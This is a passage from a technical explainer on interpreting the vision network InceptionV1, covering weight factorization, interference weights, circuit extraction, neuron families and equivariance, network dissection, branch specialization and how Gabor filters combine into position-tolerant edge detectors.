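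To see the effect of the constraint, suppose a neuron has three inputs, each with weights at two positions, left and right. Input A has weights (+2, −2), B has (+1, −1) and C has (−3, +3). If the channel factors could be negative, a single component would reproduce these weights exactly, with the spatial pattern (+1, −1) and the channel factor (2, 1, −3). One-sided NMF needs two components: A and B with the pattern (+1, −1), and C with the pattern (−1, +1). The two components are easier to interpret, because a person can picture an arrangement of features like "A and B on the left, C on the right" more readily than "twice A plus B minus three times C". A non-negative factor is also a direction over the input neurons, so feature visualization can make an image of it. However, the constraint partly causes the separation into opposing groups, so the researcher still has to check that the members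 of each group have something in common besides their weights.

For a quick look at an unfamiliar layer, *Visualizing Weights* recommends using three components, coloured red, green and blue, so that each neuron becomes one small colour picture. The picture shows whether the neuron has learned a spatial structure, but doesn't identify the features. In the last layers of InceptionV1, this technique revealed horizontal bands in the weights of many neurons.

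Factors also have drawbacks. One factor can combine features that a person would want to separate, such as detectors for opposite changes in texture that feed the same boundary detector. The ReLU acts on individual neurons, so a factor's value doesn't determine which of its neurons are above zero. Factorizing separately for each neuron produces a different set of groups each time, so the explanations are hard to connect unless the researcher converts the groups back into neurons. Bottlenecks also complicate the evidence, because they already force the weights into a small number of combinations. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* raises this problem about its two texture factors, but similar factors also appeared in networks without the bottleneck.

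### Which connections to show

A diagram that shows ten of 256 inputs leaves out 246, whose combined effect may be large. Suppose the ten have a weight of 1 each and the rest have a weight of 0.1. The ten account for 80% of the sum of the squared weights, but if all the inputs are equally active, the ten contribute 10 and the others contribute 24.6. *Visualizing Weights* acknowledges that nobody knew how much of the explanation lay in this long tail of small weights.

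Ranking by size has a more basic problem. A researcher could multiply all the incoming weights and the bias of a mixed3a neuron by ten, and divide all its outgoing weights by ten, without changing the network's predictions. The neuron would drop in every ranking of mixed3b inputs even though its influence was the same. Multiplying each grid by the input neuron's typical activation on photographs would correct for this, but the ranking would then depend on a set of images.

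In 2021 the Circuits researchers hoped that networks with few non-zero weights would reduce the long tail. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) supports that hope for small language models. Training with most weights held at zero produced simpler circuits, in which many neurons corresponded to concepts such as "depth of list nesting". For a fixed total number of parameters, more zeros made the models easier to interpret but less capable. These models were trained to be sparse, so the result doesn't show that the small weights in an ordinary network like InceptionV1 are unimportant.

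### Large weights that don't help

Recent work on language models has found that even the largest weights can be misleading. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) describes how superposition can cause this. Features share channels, so a useful connection can also create useless ones.

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for such interference weights in a trained transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Their transformer had one layer and 2.9 million parameters. Its parts pass information through a shared list of 256 numbers. Multiplying the matrices on either side of that list gave about 331 million "virtual weights" between tokens (pieces of text), positions, features and predictions. These are the transformer's equivalent of expanded weights.

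The researchers measured each weight's effectiveness, meaning how much it changed the model's predictions on real text, and its helpfulness, meaning how much the prediction error rose when they removed it. The largest weight from the token "IN" to the model's predictions favoured "utions", a continuation that never occurs in the training data, so the weight could only do harm. Across the whole sample, helpful and harmful weights occurred at every magnitude. In some places, though, size did indicate helpfulness. For example, the largest weights of a feature for Chinese text were helpful and made obvious sense.

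Effectiveness was a better guide. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, and removing the least effective 70% raised the error by only about 0.01, compared with a training error of about 3.3. But the remaining model was still not small or readable. Nearly half of a random sample of weights were helpful on average, which would mean well over 100 million helpful weights in a one-layer model.

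The 5×5 branch of mixed3b could have the same problem. It passes 256 inputs to 96 outputs through 32 bottleneck channels, and changing one input weight of a channel can affect all 96 outputs. A large expanded weight in this branch may therefore be a by-product of a connection that training strengthened for another neuron. The risk should be lower in the 1×1 branch and in conv2d2, where each connection has its own weight that training can reduce directly. Polysemantic neurons could still cause interference there, since all of a neuron's meanings share its weights.

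It is not known how common this is in InceptionV1. The transformer's virtual weights were exact products, but each of InceptionV1's bottlenecks contains a ReLU, which may block some of the interference. Nobody seems to have measured how helpful its expanded weights are. One way would be to subtract a single connection's contribution from an output neuron while the network classifies photographs, and see whether the error rises. Until someone does this, a diagram of large weights in a 5×5 branch is better treated as a hypothesis to test with drawn stimuli or by removing connections.

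Some researchers still aim to explain networks without running them on data. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025), Adler, Alistarh and Shavit fully explained several small networks from the signs of their weights and biases. *Circuit Insights* (2025) describes a tool that interprets language model features from weights alone. The tool matched or exceeded existing methods, but only for features that don't depend on context. In *Weight-based interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues identify non-linear functions such as the ReLU as the main obstacle, because finding out what a ReLU does requires giving it an input.

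### Extracting circuits automatically

The Circuits researchers chose connections by hand, without establishing how well the chosen ones reproduce the neuron. In *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022) measured how well a subset of connections does this by removing whole kernels and comparing the target neuron's activations before and after. A kernel here is the spatial grid of weights between one input channel and one output channel. To decide which kernels to keep, they ran images through the network and multiplied each kernel's output by the gradient of the target neuron with respect to that output. The average size of this product estimates how much the target would change without the kernel.

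They tested 60 neurons in each of several networks, including a version of Inception, on 2,000 ImageNet photographs. Kernels chosen by gradient-based scores preserved the neurons' activations better than kernels chosen by the size of their weights. This is evidence against ranking by size, but the comparison put that method at a disadvantage. They ranked kernels from all the earlier layers together, so a large kernel could score well even if it fed a neuron that barely affected the target. Ranking only the direct inputs of one neuron avoids that error.

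In AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, 13 kernels out of 12,864 were enough to approximate one third-layer neuron. This circuit responded mainly to a magenta dot right of centre, a much simpler feature than the neuron's visualization suggested. For other neurons, the approximation worsened quickly as kernels were removed. Because the approximation was measured by correlation, a circuit that halved every activation would still have received a perfect score.

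The method can also extract a circuit for selected images. One AlexNet neuron responded to both terrier faces and metal cylinders, and the researchers found a different circuit for each. The two circuits shared most of their first-layer kernels but overlapped less in later layers. Circuits extracted from two random halves of the same images largely overlapped. A weight diagram of such a neuron would mix the two computations.

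Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Granular Concept Circuits*, start with a neuron that an image activates unusually strongly, set its activation to zero, and record which neurons in the next layer lose activation. They keep a connection if the drop is large and if the photographs that most activate the two neurons overlap more than average. They then repeat the procedure from each new neuron until no connections qualify.

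In a test on 100 images across four convolutional networks, removing all the neurons in the circuits lowered the networks' output scores by an average of 8.60. Removing the same number of random neurons lowered them by 2.35, and removing neurons outside the circuits lowered them by less than 2. This is good evidence that the method finds neurons that matter for the image, but little evidence that the connections between them are correct. A separate test removed individual connections in the last block of one network. Performance fell as expected, but an earlier gradient-based method did slightly better. In a study with 33 people, more than 90% found the connections appropriate.

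The method discards every connection through which one neuron inhibits another, which is a serious gap for early vision. Some detectors in mixed3a respond to the absence of colour, and almost all their large weights are negative, so the method would miss most of the connections they depend on. Requiring the two neurons to share their top photographs may also exclude simple parts, such as edges, that contribute to a more specific shape.

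In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) extract circuits of connections from vision transformers. They take a photograph and a copy in which software has painted over the main object, then replace the signal along one connection at a time with the signal from the copy. If the network's preference for the correct class hardly changes, they drop the connection. They judge the final circuit by how accurately the network classifies images when only that circuit carries the original signal, and they report circuits up to ten times sparser than those from earlier methods. Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez had already pruned individual connections in 2022, although *Seeing Through Circuits* describes previous work on vision as concerned with neurons and not connections, which is true of Kwon and colleagues' main test. Hamblin and colleagues' method also suits early vision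 better, because it preserves the activity of a chosen neuron, whereas the newer method preserves the classification of a whole image.

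## Sorting neurons into families

In 2020 the Circuits researchers sorted the 1,056 neurons of early vision into families, groups within one layer that seem to detect variants of the same feature. The work grew out of Olah's plan to spend at least a little time on every neuron in InceptionV1. For each neuron, the researchers looked at feature visualizations, dataset examples, and the weights connecting it to the previous and next layers.

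Some neurons were studied much more closely than others. Curve detectors got their own article, as did high-low frequency detectors, which respond to fine texture on one side and coarse texture on the other. Many other neurons got only a few minutes of cursory inspection, so while some family names may rest on months of experiments, others may have little evidence behind them.

The researchers compared sorting neurons into families to Mendeleev arranging the chemical elements before anyone could explain the arrangement, and to biologists classifying species before genetics. They suspected that some of their families were "real", but regarded many others as categories of convenience or had low confidence in them. The families they had studied in depth are the most likely to be real. The triangle detectors of mixed3a are more doubtful, because later layers often seem to use them simply as detectors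 of several edges at once. The researchers could not sort many of the neurons in mixed3b. Some of these appear to be an intermediate step toward detecting an animal's body parts but still respond to many other things.

| Layer | Main families | Sizes of some families |
|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | Gabor filters; colour contrast | about 85% of the layer together |
| conv2d1 | complex Gabors (edge detectors that tolerate small shifts); low-frequency patterns; colour contrast | – |
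| conv2d2 | lines; tiny curves and corners; textures; colour centre-surround | lines: about 25% |
| mixed3a | high-low frequency; black and white vs. colour; curves; small circles and eyes; triangles | high-low frequency: 15 neurons (5.9%); black and white vs. colour: 9 (3.5%) |
| mixed3b | curves, circles and spirals; object boundaries; oriented fur; colour centre-surround | all curve-related: 30 neurons (6.25%), including 10 curve detectors (2.1%) |

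The share for conv2d0 comes from a Dynamically Typed newsletter item about the taxonomy, *Distill: Early Vision in CNNs*, which also reports more than a dozen families in mixed3b. The counts for the last two layers come from the Circuits articles *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, *Curve Detectors* and *Branch Specialization* (Voss and colleagues, 2021).

### Families as transformed copies

Many families consist of one feature repeated with a systematic change, such as the same curve at different angles. This is the best reason to treat a family as more than a convenient label, because it leads to predictions that an experiment can check. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, describe the pattern with a definition from group theory, the mathematics of symmetry. A function f is equivariant if

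f(g · x) = g · f(x)

for every transformation g in some group. Transforming the input and then applying f gives the same result as applying f first and then transforming the output. The transformation can take a different form on each side. An ordinary convolution is equivariant to shifts: moving the image moves the grid of activations by the same amount, if one ignores strides and pooling.

For the ten curve detectors, x is a patch of image and f(x) is a list of ten activations, (curve_1(x), …, curve_10(x)). The group is Z_10, which here means rotations by multiples of 36 degrees. When g is the 36-degree rotation, it rotates the patch on the left of the equation and moves every activation one place along the list on the right, with the last going to the front. If a curve produces the activations (0, 20, 90, 20, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), they should be (0, 0, 20, 90, 20, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) after the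 patch turns by 36 degrees.

Olah and colleagues describe this as at least approximately true of the real neurons. The even spacing is an idealization. With steps of exactly 36 degrees, no two detectors would be 90 degrees apart, yet the same article illustrates a circuit with four curve detectors at 90-degree intervals. To check a supposed family, a researcher can rotate images that excite one member and see whether the other members fire in turn. This is a much stronger test than noticing that ten feature visualizations look alike.

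Some features look the same after less than a full turn. A straight line repeats after 180 degrees, so line detectors need to cover only half a circle. Detectors for hatched textures repeat after 90 degrees.

Colour centre-surround neurons, which detect one hue in the middle and the opposite hue around it, similarly form a family whose members differ in hue. They appear as late as the seventh or eighth layer.

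Changes of scale fit the definition less well. InceptionV1 has circle detectors of many sizes, but the small ones are mostly in early layers and the large ones in later layers, so reordering the neurons of a single layer can't reproduce the effect of enlarging the image.

In the middle of the network, rotated copies become less prominent and left-right pairs are common, such as detectors for dog snouts facing either way. The mirror image of a simple arc is also a rotated copy, but no rotation turns an S-curve into a backwards S, so detecting both requires separate detectors. Olah and colleagues also found pairs that differ in ways no standard geometric operation describes, such as detectors for dog heads with long and short snouts.

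### Two transformations that overlap

Colour contrast detectors vary in both hue and orientation, and the two interact. Take a neuron that responds to green on the left and purple, roughly the opposite hue, on the right. Turning every hue by 180 degrees gives purple on the left and green on the right. Rotating the original pattern by 180 degrees gives exactly the same thing. Olah and colleagues write this as

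(hue + 180°, orientation) = (hue, orientation + 180°)

A four-by-four grid of hues and orientations, each evenly spaced around a full circle, would therefore contain eight different detectors, with every detector appearing twice. Centre-surround neurons have no such overlap, because rotation leaves them unchanged, while turning the hue by 180 degrees swaps the centre and surround colours.

### Symmetry in the weights

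If the members of two families are transformed copies, the weights between them should follow a pattern too. Olah and colleagues express it as

W(a → b) = W(T(a) → T(b))

where a and b are neurons in successive layers and T replaces each with its transformed copy. For rotations, the small grid of weights also turns. If each layer had ten evenly spaced curve detectors, the 100 connections between them would reduce to ten basic patterns, one for each difference in angle. Everything else would be a rotated copy. Olah and colleagues compare this to finding the same function pasted repeatedly into a computer program: a reader has to understand it only once.

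Sorting neurons into families saves less work in practice, because people have to find the families by looking through the neurons, which takes considerable effort. Some families have "holes" where an expected member is missing, and a member may be wired slightly differently from the others or have some other exception. Still, Olah and colleagues judged that the vast majority of features in early vision were equivariant to rotation, hue, scale or some combination of these.

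They also built the symmetry into a network loosely modelled on InceptionV1 and trained it on ImageNet. Half of its neurons had to come in 16 rotated copies, and the other half had to respond equally at every angle. In mixed3b, the network learned counterparts of several large InceptionV1 families: curve detectors, boundary detectors, oriented fur detectors and divot detectors, which respond to a sharp curve sticking out.

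Olah and colleagues regard this as a successful prediction. The architecture guaranteed that there would be rotated copies but not what they would detect, so the reappearance of curves, fur and boundaries suggests that the researchers had identified the right basic patterns in InceptionV1. The evidence is fairly weak, though. The researchers matched the families by eye, and the network had what they called "abysmal" accuracy because they had made no effort to tune it.

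### Why training might produce copies

InceptionV1's designers built in symmetry under shifts, but not under rotations or reflections. The rotated and reflected copies of neurons may exist because the task has symmetries. A cat and its mirror image should get the same label, so flipping an image should barely affect a good classifier. This explanation depends on whether symmetry in the network's overall behaviour forces its layers to be symmetric too.

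Bökman and Kahl (2023), in *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries*, showed that a network's output can be symmetric even when its hidden neurons are not. Their example has two inputs and one hidden neuron, which receives only the first input and has an outgoing weight of zero. The output is always zero, so swapping the inputs doesn't change it, but no matching neuron receives the second input. Setting the neuron's incoming weight to zero would fix this artificial case. In a more natural case they describe, an important feature appears in several orientations in every image, so a small network may need to detect only one of them.

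When the layers are symmetric, the ReLU greatly restricts the form of the symmetry. Suppose a transformation replaced the values (x, y) of two neurons with (x + y, x − y). A ReLU turns the inputs (3, −3) and (3, 0) both into (3, 0). If the transformation is applied before the ReLU, they become (0, 6) and (3, 3), which the ReLU doesn't change. No operation after the ReLU could turn (3, 0) into both of these. The only invertible linear transformations that can pass through a ReLU are reorderings of the neurons, possibly with each value multiplied by a positive number. A symmetric layer must therefore contain either sets of neurons that map to one another or neurons that map to themselves. This would explain why symmetries appear as families of individual neurons and not as complicated mixtures of them.

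Bökman and Kahl conjectured that most convolutional networks end up close to this arrangement when the training images are as likely to appear flipped as unflipped. They imagine a twin network that starts with mirrored filters and trains on mirrored images. The twin is as likely to arise as the original, and its trained filters are mirror images of the original's. An earlier conjecture is that two networks trained on the same data usually match closely, apart from the order of their neurons. If so, the original must nearly match its twin, so most of its filters have a mirrored partner or are symmetric themselves.

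They tested this on VGG11, a plain convolutional classifier, using the small photographs of the CIFAR10 dataset. They mirrored a trained network's filters, reordered the channels to match the original, and averaged the two sets of weights. If the match is poor, averaging damages the network. Networks trained on both original and flipped photographs lost 4.0% of their accuracy relative to the unmerged networks, and those trained without flipped photographs lost 5.0%, so flipping made only a modest difference. When training with flipped photographs also penalized giving an image and its mirror image different outputs, the drop in accuracy fell to 0.2%.

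On ImageNet, merging ResNet50, a deeper network, with a mirrored copy of itself lowered accuracy by 2.9 or 4.4 percentage points, depending on the training recipe. In earlier work, merging two separately trained copies lowered it by 20 points. Networks trained without labels did worse than those trained with labels, although their training encouraged them to ignore flips. The results support the conjecture for left-right reflection in ordinary classifiers, but less clearly elsewhere.

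Shahverdi, Marchetti, Bökman and colleagues (2026) proved a more general result in *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant*. If a network is exactly equivariant as a whole and its parameters are identifiable, every hidden layer has a group action that makes each layer equivariant. "Identifiable" means that any other parameters producing the same function differ only by allowed symmetries of the hidden layers, such as reordering the neurons. The theorem also covers networks with inactive or redundant neurons if the smaller network without them is identifiable.

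The idea of the proof is to transform the input and undo the effect at the output, which leaves the network's overall function unchanged because the network is equivariant. Absorbing these two operations into the weights of the first and last layers gives a second set of weights for the same function. By identifiability, the two sets differ only by a symmetry in each hidden layer, such as a reordering of its neurons. That symmetry is how the original transformation acts on the layer.

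For InceptionV1, the main obstacle is the identifiability assumption. Mathematicians have established it for networks with certain other activation functions, including the S-shaped tanh, but it remains open for deep ReLU networks. Part of the difficulty is the identity

ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x

which lets two neurons with opposite weights pass a signal along as if there were no ReLU. Shahverdi and colleagues saw something similar in small networks trained on CIFAR10 with a penalty for breaking mirror symmetry. With tanh, nearly all the first-layer filters were symmetric or had a mirrored partner, sometimes with its sign reversed. With GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU that obeys the same identity, many filters had a negated copy instead, especially in a network trained to reproduce its input.

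The theorem also requires exact symmetry, which InceptionV1 can't have. Its strided layers don't line up perfectly with a mirrored image 224 pixels wide. Bökman and Kahl found that mirroring one ResNet50's filters lowered its accuracy from 76.1% to 74.6% because of this misalignment. InceptionV1's local response normalization also depends on which channels are neighbours, so reordering the neurons can change the result.

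The theorem also doesn't determine what kind of symmetry a layer will have. Both a layer whose filters are each symmetric and a layer full of mirrored pairs satisfy the theorem, so it doesn't predict ten curve detectors or any other particular family.

The theory also doesn't fully explain the rotated copies that dominate early vision. Photographs usually have a right way up, and nothing in training requires InceptionV1 to recognize an upside-down dog, so its overall behaviour is unlikely to be symmetric under rotation. The rotated copies plausibly arise because small patches of a photograph contain edges and curves at every angle, even when whole objects don't appear at every angle. This would fit the shift from rotated copies in early layers to mirrored pairs in the middle of the network, but neither theory proves it.

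### Letting software name the neurons

Automatic labelling avoids relying on a person's impression of each neuron. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) compared neurons with Broden, a collection of images labelled with 1,197 concepts. The concepts include objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours, and most are labelled pixel by pixel.

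For each neuron, the software finds the activation level that only 0.5% of positions exceed. It enlarges the activation grid to the size of the labelled image and marks the areas above that level. It then compares the marked area M with the area L covered by a concept, using intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|

with both areas summed over the relevant images. Suppose a neuron marks 1,000 pixels, a concept covers 2,000, and 200 pixels belong to both. The IoU is 200 / 2,800, or about 0.07. That is enough for a label, because the threshold is 0.04. If several concepts pass, the neuron takes the one with the highest score.

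The procedure is repeatable and doesn't require an expert on curves, but it works badly in early vision. The Circuits researchers looked at its labels for mixed3b and found neurons that appeared to detect curves, boundaries or eyes but were weakly matched to whole objects, some of which are unlikely to be detectable so early in the network. One neuron, 3b:372, had "cat" as its best match but seemed to detect whiskers pointing left. Cats have whiskers, so the label has some basis, but it would mislead anyone who wanted to know what the neuron computes.

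Part of the problem is Broden's vocabulary. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a neuron scores poorly if it detects a recognizable concept that Broden lacks. Broden also discards position, so a "left front cat leg" counts as "cat" and "leg", along with its colour. Even a perfect match with a Broden concept would therefore miss the left-right differences that define many of the Circuits families.

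This can leave out most of a layer. In the first layer of AlexNet, only 13 of 96 neurons pass the threshold, according to a results page published by MIT CSAIL, the laboratory behind the method. Their labels include "sky", "veined" and "red". A filter that responds to oriented stripes may well get the label "veined" because nothing in the vocabulary fits better. People also have trouble describing early neurons. In a separate test by Zhou and colleagues, they found valid descriptions for 57 of the 96 neurons in AlexNet's first layer. They had more trouble with low-level detectors, especially textures, than with the object detectors of the last convolutional layer.

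### Sorting by branch

InceptionV1's mixed layers divide their neurons into parallel branches. The designers chose the filter sizes and the number of neurons in each branch, but training determined what each neuron would detect. If the families did not reflect any structure in the network, their members should be scattered across the branches.

Voss and colleagues found the opposite. All nine of the neurons in mixed3a that distinguish black and white from colour are in its 5×5 branch, which contains 32 of the layer's 256 neurons. If the nine had landed at random, the probability of this would be

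(32/256) × (31/255) × … × (24/248) ≈ 2.5 × 10⁻⁹

In mixed3b, all 30 curve-related neurons are in the 5×5 branch, which has 96 of the layer's 480 neurons. The same calculation gives a probability of about 2 × 10⁻²³. Voss and colleagues report the two probabilities as less than 1 in 10⁸ and less than 1 in 10²⁰.

They noticed these patterns before calculating the probabilities, which makes the figures look more impressive than they should. Even so, chance is a very unlikely explanation, because allowing for 1,000 possible combinations of family and branch would raise the first probability only to about 2.5 in a million.

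Filter size might explain why the 5×5 branch of mixed3b specializes in curves, since its filters are the largest and could be the most useful for detecting them. Voss and colleagues reply that mixed3a and mixed3b are neighbouring layers with similar features, yet the 5×5 branch of mixed3a has no curve detectors and that of mixed3b has no colour detectors. This is a reasonable argument that filter size isn't the whole explanation, but it doesn't rule out that filter size contributes.

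The researchers propose that a feedback loop groups similar neurons in the same branch. Once the first part of a branch contains a few features useful for detecting curves, the second part can build curve detectors from them, and training then favours more such features in the first part. Neurons that need similar inputs end up together because branches have limited access to each other's intermediate results.

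A related pattern exists in layers without branches. Voss and colleagues took the absolute values of the weights between the first two layers of an InceptionV1 variant and applied singular value decomposition, which finds the main patterns of connection between neurons. The strongest pattern separated colour from black and white, and the next appeared to separate coarse detail from fine. A copy trained on photographs of places gave the same result. They then trained a network with its first layer split into four branches, which specialized in high-frequency black and white, mid-frequency mostly black and white, mid-frequency colour, and low-frequency colour.

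Branches can support a broad grouping of shapes, but they are too coarse to replace the taxonomy. The 5×5 branch of mixed3b contains neurons for curves, circles and spirals, along with 66 neurons that aren't curve-related. Many of the 66 detect boundaries, eyes or fur, and may be built from some of the same simpler features as the curve neurons.

### Whether the families belong to the network

The researchers asked whether their taxonomy reflected fundamental clusters or was merely helpful to people and somewhat arbitrary. There are good reasons to worry that it was somewhat arbitrary. They sorted the neurons partly from pictures, in which people readily see curves, eyes and fur. They had no fixed rule for membership, and they could put a neuron that fitted nowhere into a leftover group without treating it as evidence against the scheme. Only one team did the sorting, so the results can't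 show whether another team would have grouped the neurons the same way.

The features may not have natural boundaries. A straight line shades into a gentle curve and then into a tight one, so where one family ends may be as much a convention as where blue becomes green. The network doesn't use the family names, and the next layer can combine neurons from any families that help it classify photographs. The triangle detectors that later layers use for edges may be an example.

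The best evidence against this doubt doesn't depend on the names. People could have imagined a resemblance among 30 feature visualizations, but they couldn't have moved the corresponding neurons into one branch. When an image is rotated, activity passes from one curve detector to the next, which is also hard to attribute to a person's taste in categories. However, this evidence covers only some of the families, and the branch test supports broad groups more than narrow ones.

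An algorithm that needs no human labels offers some further support for these families. In neuroscience, a tuning dimension is a stimulus property, such as orientation, that accounts for much of the variation in a group of neurons' responses. *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (2020) describes the algorithm, which found these dimensions first in an artificial set of Gabor filters and then in the first two layers of InceptionV1. The families were least controversial in those two layers, so the result doesn't settle the harder cases in mixed3b.

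Zhou and colleagues tested whether individual neurons are special. They replaced a layer's neurons with random mixtures that preserved all the information in the layer. The mixtures were just as useful for classification but matched far fewer human concepts, so the match between neurons and concepts isn't only a matter of imagination. A family of neurons can still be incomplete if some of its features are spread across several neurons. Gorton used sparse autoencoders to look for such features in the first five convolutional layers, and *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) used them to study branches in later layers.

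Bökman and Kahl's matching procedure could extend the evidence to more families. A researcher could rotate all the filters in the first five layers by 90 degrees, which moves their weights without blurring them, and use software to match each rotated neuron with the original neuron that behaves most like it. If the matches stayed within the 2020 families, the network's activity would support the human sorting. Families based on a loose resemblance, such as some of the textures, may have no transformation to test.

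## The first two layers: edges, colour contrast and tolerance to position

Anyone can check the neuron families in conv2d0 directly against the weights, because the layer's inputs are pixels. Most of the layer's neurons are Gabor filters or colour-contrast detectors. A Gabor filter responds to an edge or stripe at one orientation and position. Conv2d1 combines these filters into neurons that still prefer one orientation but tolerate small shifts in position and respond whichever side of the edge is dark. Neuroscientists had described cells with much the same behaviour in the visual cortex of cats half a century earlier.

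### Gabor filters

A Gabor filter is a wave multiplied by a bell-shaped window. Ma (2025), in *Goodfellow Deep Learning*, a set of notes on a textbook, gives the weight at pixel (x, y) as

w(x, y) = α · exp(−β_x·x′² − β_y·y′²) · cos(f·x′ + φ)

x′ = (x − x₀)·cos τ + (y − y₀)·sin τ

y′ = −(x − x₀)·sin τ + (y − y₀)·cos τ

The cosine produces the stripes, and the exponential makes them fade with distance from the centre (x₀, y₀). The angle τ sets the direction in which light and dark alternate, so the stripes run at right angles to it. The frequency f sets how fine the stripes are, with one light and one dark stripe together taking up 2π/f pixels. A larger β_x makes the pattern fade faster across the stripes, and a larger β_y makes it fade faster along them. The amplitude α scales all the weights. The phase φ shifts the stripes relative to the centre, which changes what the filter detects.

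For vertical stripes with a cycle of 6 pixels, β_x = 0.1, α = 1 and φ = 0, the middle row of a 7×7 filter is (−0.41, −0.34, 0.45, 1, 0.45, −0.34, −0.41), which responds to a bright line with darker surroundings. Changing φ to −90° makes the row (0, −0.58, −0.78, 0, 0.78, 0.58, 0), and the filter responds to an edge that is brighter on the right. The first pattern is even (its left and right halves mirror each other), and the second is odd. *Emergence of Lie symmetries in functional architectures learned by CNNs* (2021) fitted Gabor functions to the first-layer filters of another convolutional network and found both kinds at a range of orientations.

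### Viewing a filter as an image

A conv2d0 filter has 7 × 7 × 3 = 147 weights, three at each position, for red, green and blue. To draw the filter, a researcher treats each set of three as the colour of one pixel. Weights can be negative and colours can't, so the usual step is to rescale them, for example with

colour = 0.5 + w / (2m)

where m is the filter's largest absolute weight. If m is 0.2, the weights (0.2, −0.2, 0.2) become (1, 0, 1), a strong purple, and (−0.2, 0.2, −0.2) become pure green. Three equal weights give a shade of grey, so a filter that responds only to brightness looks like a small black and white photograph of stripes. Mid-grey stands for a weight of zero. A grey area in the picture therefore means that the filter ignores that part of the image, and doesn't mean that it prefers grey there.

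Among all patches with the same overall contrast around mid-grey, the one that excites the neuron most has the same pattern as the weights, because a weighted sum is largest when the two patterns are proportional. Such a picture can therefore be made directly from the weights, without optimization.

Colour-contrast detectors look like two patches of roughly opposite hue side by side. Suppose a simplified one has red, green and blue weights of (−1, 2, −1) on its left and (1, −2, 1) on its right. Green on the left and purple on the right each contribute 2, for a total of 4. Swapping the colours gives −4, which the ReLU sets to zero. White, black and grey contribute nothing on either side, so even a sharp black and white edge does not activate this detector.

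### Why the filters are messy

The filters in InceptionV1 only roughly match these descriptions. Their stripes are uneven, and their colours are less cleanly separated than in the first layers of other vision models, so Olah and colleagues illustrated first-layer features with the cleaner weights from TF-Slim, a TensorFlow library with its own version of InceptionV1.

They thought batch normalization was the likely reason. The TF-Slim version uses this technique, which was introduced after the original InceptionV1. During training, it adjusts each channel so that its values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the current batch of images, then applies a learned scale and offset. This helps the error signal reach the early layers of a deep network. Back-propagation passes the signal down through every layer, and if each of twenty layers shrank it by a fifth, only about 1% would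 reach the bottom. A first layer that receives a weak or noisy signal may still have some of the randomness of its starting weights after training. If this explanation is right, InceptionV1's auxiliary classifiers didn't strengthen the signal enough.

The Circuits researchers acknowledged that they could not tell whether weak gradients were the cause. The two versions come from separate training runs, which may have differed in other respects. The researchers also mentioned Adam, an optimizer that came into wide use after InceptionV1. One way to test this would be to train the same network with and without batch normalization, keep everything else the same, and measure how well Gabor functions fit the filters. Several runs of each version would show how much the filters vary by chance.

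### Pairs of opposite sign

In InceptionV1 and other vision models, Gabor filters almost always come in pairs, where one filter's weights are roughly the negative of the other's. Negating the weights is the same as changing the phase in the Gabor formula by 180 degrees. The pairs make sense because the ReLU discards a filter's negative responses. If a filter's weighted sum is r, the opposite filter computes −r and so responds exactly when r is negative.

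The colour-reversed images that Hamblin and colleagues found to inhibit conv2d0 neurons most are therefore roughly the preferred images of those neurons' partners.

The partner of an odd filter is also a copy rotated by 180 degrees. For example, rotating "dark left, bright right" gives "bright left, dark right". Rotating an even filter doesn't produce its partner. A bright line between dark ones looks the same after half a turn, so the network has to learn the dark line separately.

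### From Gabor filters to complex Gabors

Conv2d1 has 1×1 filters, so each connection from a conv2d0 neuron is a single weight. Some conv2d1 neurons have positive weights from several Gabor filters at similar orientations, including both members of opposite-sign pairs. The Circuits researchers call these neurons complex Gabors.

To see what one pair contributes, ignore the biases and the pooling between the layers for the moment. If both connections have a weight of 1, the sum is

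ReLU(r) + ReLU(−r) = |r|

because one term is always zero and the other equals the size of r. An edge with r = 3 and the reversed edge with r = −3 both give 3, so the sum no longer depends on which side is dark.

Without the ReLU, the sum would be r − r = 0 for every image. The expanded weights from the pixels to an ideal complex Gabor would therefore all be zero, even though the neuron responds strongly to edges.

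One pair is still sensitive to position. As a grating, a regular pattern of light and dark stripes, slides across the filters, the weighted sum varies as cos θ, where θ is the shift and 360 degrees is a full cycle. Its absolute value drops to zero twice per cycle. A second pair, with its stripes a quarter of a cycle away from the first, computes sin θ and −sin θ and responds most strongly at those points.

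| Shift θ | ReLU(cos θ) | ReLU(−cos θ) | ReLU(sin θ) | ReLU(−sin θ) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 30° | 0.87 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.37 |
| 45° | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 | 0 | 1.41 |
| 90° | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 135° | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | 1.41 |
| 180° | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 240° | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.87 | 1.37 |

Each input is zero for half of the cycle, but the sum stays between 1 and about 1.41 because (|cos θ| + |sin θ|)² = 1 + |sin 2θ|, which lies between 1 and 2. The neuron is still selective for orientation, since a grating at right angles to the filters excites none of the four inputs.

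### What pooling adds

The max pooling before conv2d1 makes the response steadier. Its window covers 3×3 positions spaced 2 pixels apart. With vertical stripes that repeat every 8 pixels, neighbouring positions differ by a quarter of a cycle, so each input to conv2d1 is the largest response across three phases. The sum of the four inputs then stays between 2.83 and 3.16, so its highest value is 12% above its lowest, compared with 41% without pooling.

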